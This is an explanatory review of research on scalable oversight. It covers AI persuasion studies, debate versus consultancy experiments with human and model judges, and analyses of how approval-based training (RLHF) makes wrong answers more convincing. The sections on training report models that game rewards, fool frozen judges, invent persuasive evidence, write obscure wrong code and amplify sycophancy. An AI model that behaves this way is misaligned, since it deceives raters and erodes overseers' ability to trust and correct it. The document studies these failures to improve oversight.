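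Accuracy can also depend on which side a model is arguing for. Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* discusses a separate set of experiments on elections in several countries. Models in those experiments made substantially more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even when instructed to remain truthful. Raters with little ability to check claims would not correct this imbalance, and raters with strong party loyalties might add their own bias.

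### From persuasion to ordinary approval

These experiments show that people often fail to resist a wrong argument, but they don't measure how often raters approve wrong answers. Approval-based training records only the rating, which can differ from the answer's effect on belief. Someone can be persuaded by an answer they dislike, or may rate an answer highly when they already agreed with it.

The models also had unusual instructions, since developers don't normally tell a chatbot to defend a conspiracy theory and make up the evidence. As with Jones and colleagues' experiments, the results may not carry over to errors that a model makes on its own. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more guarded than someone who just wants information.

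Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want help with a task. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, 89.5% of users' political messages were for looking up information, writing or working with documents. A user who asks for a summary of a tax rule may not expect an argument and may have no opinion to defend.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries of the Seattle strike and of student protests in 1968, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. For one version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher, with no political slant. Its readers then gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, than Wikipedia readers did (an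 average of 3.57 against 3.47 on a five-point scale). Readers of deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of deliberately conservative ones averaged 3.36.

The effects are small and the study covers only two events. But every summary would pass a fact-check, so neither checking the facts nor asking about accuracy would distinguish them. A rater would have to choose between them on some other basis. Political sympathy is an obvious candidate, though Shu and colleagues didn't ask readers which summary they preferred.

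In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results on publicly debated topics, with or without an AI summary that stressed either health harms or health benefits. Their attitudes shifted toward the position the summary took. They also rated how useful the summaries were, which is something like approval, and gave higher ratings to those that emphasized harms. The researchers had assigned the emphasis, so training a model on those ratings would teach it to warn people more often, whether or not the evidence supported a warning.

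A well-supported answer can also be less persuasive when readers distrust its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions by defending the consensus view among academic economists, under instructions not to fabricate evidence. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A rater who distrusts a model's politics may likewise mark down a correct answer about tariffs or rent control.

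## What debate between models adds, by type of question

In most of the persuasion experiments on conspiracy theories, quiz questions and politics, people heard only one side. Debate adds a second model that argues for the opposing answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so both debaters would do best by being honest. This works only if the judge can recognize when one debater has exposed the other's lie.

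### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

Suppose a judge who has not read a long story must decide whether a character sold a house before or after a parent's death. In direct answering, the judge picks one of the two answers without help. In a consultancy, a stronger model that has read the story argues for one answer. The judge can ask it questions and decides after a fixed number of rounds, often three. In a debate, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers. Each can quote the story and reply to the other's earlier arguments, and the judge reads the whole exchange before choosing.

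In most experiments the researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) describes this as imitating a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Such raters reward a good argument equally whether its answer is right or wrong. Training then doesn't favor the right answer, and on a two-choice question the model might as well choose at random.

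Random assignment also makes the judge's accuracy easy to interpret. With a1 and a0 again standing for the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts,

accuracy = ½·a1 + ½·(1 − a0) = ½ + ½·(a1 − a0)

A judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the truth advantage. For example, if a judge accepts 80% of the arguments for correct answers and 60% of those for wrong ones, the truth advantage is 20 percentage points and the judge is right 60% of the time.

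Assigned consultancy picks the model's side at random, but real models choose the right answer more often than chance, so it is a weak baseline for debate. Some researchers use open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Direct answering is also a useful comparison, because debate adds nothing unless it makes the judge more accurate.

### Texts that the judge can't read

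Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison across types of question. They took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets and used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant and the debaters. Four models, most of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as judges in place of humans. Three of the sets asked about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not, and a tool confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. Five sets had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions chosen to test truthfulness. The ninth set included images, which both the judge and the debaters could see.

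Debate led to more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy on all these types of task. The comparison with direct answering was less favorable.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
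| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Debate clearly helped when the debaters could supply facts from a text the judge lacked, though judges did better still when they read the text themselves. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained either a little or nothing from judging a debate. Kenton and colleagues consider the results for these two judges the most informative in this setting, since one of the other judges was probably too weak to use the arguments and the other was no weaker than the debaters. Three-round debates were no more useful than one-round debates. The researchers suspect that judge models do relatively well at answering directly because their training includes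 many plain questions and few debates.

When the model chose its own side, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept its choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent always defended the other answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the correct ones.

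Catching more wrong answers does not necessarily make a judge more accurate if the judge also rejects more correct ones. When a model is right 88% of the time, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by about seven to one, so a judge who rejects one more of every hundred correct answers must catch about seven more of every hundred wrong answers to keep the same overall accuracy. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall after open consultancy than after open debate. A developer might still prefer debate for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake.

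Every debater that Kenton and colleagues tested won more often when defending the correct answer. This advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more skilled. The debaters' earlier training for honesty may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. If so, debaters trained only to win would have a smaller advantage when defending the correct answer.

### A critic for code, logic and mathematics

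The debates that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran were closer to reviews, because the second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic that read the first copy's solution and was free to agree with it. In the logic puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The mathematics problems come mostly from olympiad-style collections, and the coding problems come from programming contests.

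The table gives macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on the verdicts "correct" and "wrong". For the third column, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. For the fifth, it also saw the critic's first message. In full debate, it saw rebuttals from both sides as well.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
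| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
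| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate reliably beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings: both in logic, the first two in mathematics and the first in code. Compared with the solution alone, debate in mathematics helped only the first pairing, by about 0.05, made no difference to the second and lowered the score of the third. Consultancy lowered all three scores by 0.07 to 0.11. When Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from the less capable pairings, they found that a model's extended defense of its own solution often led the judge to agree wrongly. Much of debate's apparent benefit in mathematics therefore comes from avoiding the harm done by consultancy. In logic and for one pairing in code, debate beat the solution alone by 0.15 to 0.19.

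Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first message, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant who worked independently did not match debate, so the benefit seems to depend on criticism and not just on more text.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped with code and logic only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarizing them. In the pairings that benefited, judges did some checking of their own in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed. In the gpt-oss pairing on code, the figure was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had just five pairings and the two conditions always held or failed together.

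Checking did not protect judges from a mistaken critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge gave the right verdict on 88% of solutions when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong, compared with 90% and 56% in the gpt-oss pairing. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify the solution for themselves. The high rates of checking are compatible with this because they cover only correct verdicts. The gap probably overstates how much judges defer, since critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would be more likely to fail anyway. The critic and judge also came from the same family of models in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors.

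If the judge mostly repeats the critic's verdict, the developer is effectively relying on the critic. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also objected that a critic that is free to agree makes this an elaborate grading system rather than an adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that description. Their results support asking a capable and honest critic for a second opinion on code and logic, but they didn't test a critic that tries to win with a bad argument.

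### People judging claims about COVID-19

Human judges have done better on contested factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people in the United States judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. One statement was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral and bacterial particles than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. GPT-4o acted as consultant or as both debaters, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. Scientific papers provided the ground truth. The table shows the share of correct judgments in 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions.

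| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for skeptical judges. Rahman and colleagues also report that judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that difference arises because consultancy made them less accurate. For skeptical judges, the 4.7-point difference between the two methods was not significant.

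In the published subgroups, judges ended up agreeing with a lone consultant in about 84% of the sessions in which it was right, but also in 63% of those in which it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. When a wrong consultant contradicted a judge whose first answer had been correct, the judge gave up the correct answer about half of the time. Debate reduced such losses. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

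Judges also had a better sense of their own reliability after debate. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from one advisor. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

The debaters had sources, as in the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, and part of the benefit may have come from the facts they cited. Reading the sources alone might have helped participants even more, but no group did this. Rahman and colleagues also ran debates on climate claims, but only AI models judged them, so we don't know how well people would judge those claims. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o as a judge was right 70% of the time after debate, like the human participants, and 78.5% of the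 time when the researchers gave it personas modeled on those participants.

### People judging little-known technologies

Many people had opinions about COVID-19 before they took part. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten technologies that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements for each. In five experiments with 507 people, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the technology, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 served as the consultant and as both debaters.

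| Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterward | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterward | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The first result is statistically significant but less secure than it looks. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group. If that was partly bad luck, its accuracy would tend to move back toward 50% when people answered again. The 9-point difference between the groups afterward could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern in many more sessions, which makes the result more persuasive.

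Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions, so that someone who reads a debate on American policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for instance, might do better on a question about a crash in 2000. The evidence doesn't establish this, because accuracy on the related questions did not differ significantly from chance. The p-value of 1.0 includes a strict correction for testing many hypotheses at once, so a real effect remains possible. They point out that people were about as accurate on the related questions as on the debated ones, but the margin of error on that difference runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher.

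Combining several people's verdicts looked promising. When small groups voted after a debate, with confident votes counting for more, the group decision was correct 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. The group votes reuse judgments from the other experiments, so they don't independently confirm that debate works.

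Debate affected AI judges less consistently. Without an assigned belief, several already answered most questions correctly before the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance. A judge that already has the right answer has little to gain from a debate and is exposed to a skilled argument for the wrong one. This may explain some of the losses, but not why two strong models moved in opposite directions.

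### Rhetoric and partial fact-checking

The debaters in these experiments mostly argued from evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetoric designed to exploit common biases in judgment. Each of 369 people read a debate about which of two suspects in a short detective story was guilty, without seeing the story. The researchers applied one of four rhetorical techniques to the side accusing either the real culprit or the innocent suspect.

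The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The four estimates were similar, but none was significant by itself. Judges chose the side with the manipulated argument in about 59% of all 297 manipulated debates, and in 62% of the 196 for which the researchers coded a written explanation. If the techniques had no effect, the figure would be about 50%, because each side received them equally often. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side when asked afterward. Those who did were less likely to have chosen that side, but no more likely to have picked the real culprit.

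Rhetoric may be less effective in ordinary debates than in those Liu and colleagues studied. They kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, and one of the techniques added a supporting reason as well as changing the style. Only one side used a technique in each debate. If both did, their advantages might cancel out, although the judge would then have to separate the evidence from both sides' rhetoric.

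Human judges did poorly even in the debates without manipulation, where about 37 of 72 (51%) picked the culprit. The task was hard because the researchers chose a rival suspect whom readers of the original story had blamed more often than any other innocent person. No group answered without a debate, so the debates may still have helped.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and accuracy among judges who explained their reasoning ranged from 29% in one story to 72% in another. The stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

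A judge that can check only a few facts can choose the dishonest side more often than one that can check none. In an informal experiment, two AI models debated questions about invented countries, and an AI judge could ask a fact-checker whether particular claims matched the official description. A large judge model chose the dishonest side in 1.9% of debates with no checks, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. It made no mistakes with 20 checks, though in only 39 debates. A smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

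Sometimes the judge picked an essentially true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker rejected it over a detail that the description did not mention. In other cases the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and gave that side too much credit. The first problem is partly due to a crude fact-checker, but the second would remain even with a perfect one. GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories were similarly accurate but misleading. The debate experiment did not test whether people make the same mistakes.

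### Models that try to agree

Some researchers have had models collaborate instead of compete. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two different models independently answer expert-level questions, mainly in the sciences, and kept 620 on which the models disagreed. The models then had up to five rounds to try to find the specific assumption or step behind each disagreement, and either could change its answer. Afterward, a weaker model judged the result.

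| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After two independent consultancies | 57.0% |
| After the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

The collaborative method did best on average, while debate did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. The team tested the methods on questions where exactly one of the two models was right, so a judge choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. With debate, these weak judges did only as well as that, so debate helped them narrow many options down to two but not choose between the two.

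A weakness of the collaborative method is that the judge contributes almost nothing. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the models agree on the right answer. When they agree on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge has no opposing argument to consider. On the hardest set of questions, one pair of models led judges to the correct answer about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% when the same models argued independently. Accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly above the collaborative method.

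Collaboration also assumes that both models are trying to be right. A dishonest model could persuade its partner and so avoid the judge's scrutiny. Stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate than with collaboration, perhaps because they could follow the conflicting arguments and learn from them.

### Questions that suit debate, and questions nobody has tested

Debate seems most likely to move a judge toward the truth when a debater can point to specific evidence that the judge lacks but can use. Examples are a quotation in a reading task, an input that makes a program fail, and a square that breaks the proposed rule in a grid puzzle. The COVID-19 claims probably belong here too, because they were narrow and published research could settle them. Debate seems much less likely to help when the judge can see everything relevant but can't follow the reasoning. With weak AI judges, debate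 added little in mathematics, and on expert-level questions the judges chose between two rival answers no better than chance.

The tests on code, logic and mathematics used only AI judges, while the tests with human judges used factual claims and detective stories. A programmer might use a critic's failing example better than a small model does, because a person can run the program, but none of these studies checked this.

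The effect of debate on human judges is unknown for most of medicine, law and finance. Jiang and colleagues drew some questions from a collection that includes legal and medical exams, but they don't report results for those subjects separately, and their judges were models. A patient choosing between two treatments could resemble a judge in the COVID-19 study if the choice depends on a published finding. But if it depends on how a specialist would weigh several symptoms, the patient may have no way to tell which debater is right.

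Questions of historical explanation and political judgment also may not have a single correct answer. Nearly all of these experiments guaranteed that one of the two answers was correct, and when researchers assigned the sides, one debater always argued for it. In a debate over whether the Seattle strike ended because of union pressure or public hostility, both causes may have mattered, or a third may have mattered more, so the judge could pick the better-argued side and still be wrong.

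## What training on approval does to the gap

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested raters on answers that nobody had optimized to win those raters' approval. The false-positive rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that raters approve. Training on approval makes those answers more common and the wrong answers that raters reject rarer, so the rate can rise a long way even if raters judge each answer as they did before.

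### How optimization changes the mix of answers

When developers measure drift from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard choice, the best possible trade-off between reward and the β-weighted penalty has an exact formula. If π0 is the probability that the starting model gives a particular answer, π the probability after training and r the answer's reward, then

π ∝ π0 · exp(r/β)

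Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from maximizing Σ π·r − β Σ π·ln(π/π0) while holding the total probability at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(π/π0) = r/β + a constant. Real training algorithms only approximate this result.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question. Half of its answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of those. Another 45% are plainly wrong, and raters approve 20% of those. The remaining 5% are persuasively wrong, and raters approve 90% of those. If the reward is the approval rate, the formula gives these results.

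| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | All answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 54% | 27% |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 0.2% | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| β = 0.05 | 58% | under 0.1% | 42% | 84% | 90% |
| β = 0.025 | 15% | under 0.1% | 85% | 88% | 90% |

A developer who tested these raters before training the model would find that they approve 80% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones, a respectable d′ of about 1.5. After training, the same raters approve about 90% of wrong answers, a higher rate than for correct ones, even though they would still judge any given answer the same way.

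Training helps at first because it removes the plainly wrong answers. As β falls, an answer becomes more common only while its reward is above the average for the model's current answers. Correct answers score well above the starting average of 0.54, but they start to become less common once the average passes 0.8. Their share peaks at about 83%, when β is about 0.175. The approval rate keeps rising after that, so a developer who tracks only approval won't see that correctness has started to fall.

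The drop is steep because the formula magnifies small differences in reward. Persuasively wrong answers have an approval rate only 10 points higher than correct ones, but this multiplies their odds against correct answers by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 0.1 and 55 when it is 0.025. With no penalty, the model gives only the answer with the highest reward. Raising raters' approval of the persuasively wrong answers from 79% to 81% would then switch the model from always correct to always wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes this kind of instability and proves that adding a reward for variety in the model's behavior makes the change gradual, though it reduces the main reward somewhat.

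The starting share of each error also matters. If only 0.05% of the answers were persuasively wrong at the start, they would make up just 5% at β = 0.025. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 12 training runs against model judges. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified the first flaw the model exploited in only 6 of the 12 runs. Multiplying that rate by how often the starting model produced each kind of answer identified the flaw in all 12.

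### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing to people, using two tasks with a ground truth. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second, the model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

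For the reading questions, they trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one imitated the votes of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B but had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

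The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and gave them the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
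|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. If about half of the reading answers were correct throughout, the figures for approval and wrong verdicts imply that these evaluators' approval rate for correct answers also fell by about 10 percentage points, so they had not simply become more lenient.

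Evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard with the trained model. They spent slightly longer checking its programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 for the starting model's) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In the reading task, the starting model sometimes defended one answer and ended up supporting the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing.

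When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's errors misled people far less often. This suggests the faulty reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

### Flaws in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment was not a test of ordinary RLHF. The training program cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. In 86–88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the remaining text was not enough to determine the correct answer. Neither reward model received the passage, so both scored the argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

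A model in this position usually can't find the right answer and isn't reliably rewarded when it does, but it can still raise its reward by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the language model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. They had also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. When they tested the new model and prompting with the passage cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full passage.

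Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this last version, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. The original claim was that approval rises while accuracy stays about the same, and a model stuck near chance doesn't rule that out. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would find their retrained model's errors. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, people might still accept many of its wrong answers as correct.

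The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain why the programs were hard to read. They did not rerun this experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defense of using a reward model that can't check a long passage. It is a weaker defense of cutting the language model's input, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the text. The original paper did not mention either restriction.

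The human measurements are still valid despite the criticism. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people approved more of the answers given after training. The reading results show what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about correctness and the model has little chance of being right. They don't show how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and Chandna and colleagues think the setup inflated it. A model that answers medical questions has usually learned a good deal of medicine, so training on approval can make it more accurate as well as more persuasive. The programming result is probably sounder, because most of the problems were complete and the reward was based on how evaluators tested programs.

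*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but in one set of tests it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Model judges before and after training

Model judges allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can freeze the judge so that only the answers change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first.

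On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%, while the share of correct answers it approved stayed at about 96%, so d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. A frozen copy of the original judge showed nearly the same increase on a smaller sample, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, so this model was not exploiting the usual preference for long answers.

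Judges that were not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of a three-model panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted still rose from 41% to 73%.

A judge's approval rate can exceed a model's accuracy only to the extent that the model makes errors. With p for accuracy and a1 and a0 for the approval rates of correct and wrong answers, the difference is

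approval − accuracy = (1 − p)·a0 − p·(1 − a1)

which is never more than 1 − p. When Zhou let the model reason first, it started at 84% accuracy, and after training the difference was only about 9 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the errors that remained.

The outcome also varied by chance. When Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B, the false-positive rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Training on the true answers, as a control, produced no increase.

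In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on similar problems against several frozen judges, in 12 combinations. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it approved 80% of correct answers. The table covers five of the combinations, all with a half-billion-parameter model that started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after 101–150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
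|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Judges that discriminated better before training were generally fooled less after it, so a measurement before training has some predictive value. But it greatly understates the rate at which judges are fooled after training, and the size of the error varies between judges. The middle three judges started within two points of one another and finished 13 points apart.

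No combination gained more than 4 points in average accuracy at any stage. Training the larger of the two models on true answers instead raised its accuracy by about 5 points. The smaller model gained nothing measurable even from true answers, so the judges weren't the reason it failed to improve, although the weaker judges probably did cause the steep falls in accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one tidy solution that correctly worked out three quantities, 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

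Judges did much better when they had to work out an answer before judging. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the trained model's errors. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1%. Zhou also trained a model using rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and that judge's false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout training. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. The judge here was right 93% of the time, so the model it supervised, which had to answer without reasoning, had no advantage over it.

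### When training increases agreement with the user

Raters may favor some error only slightly, or only on some questions, and the effect of training is then harder to guess. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the optimal model to work out exactly when training makes a given kind of bad answer more common. Their main case is agreement with a user's false belief. For a single prompt, let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

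Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers and Z is their average value of exp(r/β). Since Z is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

When optimization is weak (a large β), the outcome depends on which group has the higher average reward. As optimization gets stronger, the exponential gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, and a few of them can reverse the result. This happens in the three-answer example if "agreeing" is replaced by "wrong". Wrong answers have an average reward of 0.27, compared with 0.8 for correct ones, so moderate training makes them rarer. But one in ten wrong answers scores 0.9, and once β falls below about 0.043, wrong answers become more common than they were before training. Most measures of the gap compare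 average approval rates, so they can't predict the effect of strong optimization.

Any change also depends on the starting model giving a mix of answers. If it never agrees with a particular false belief, training has no such answers to amplify.

Raters' biases enter the reward through comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, agreeing answers get the higher average reward when the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) across pairs is above zero. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is absurd. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about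 −0.1, so the reward slightly favors correction.

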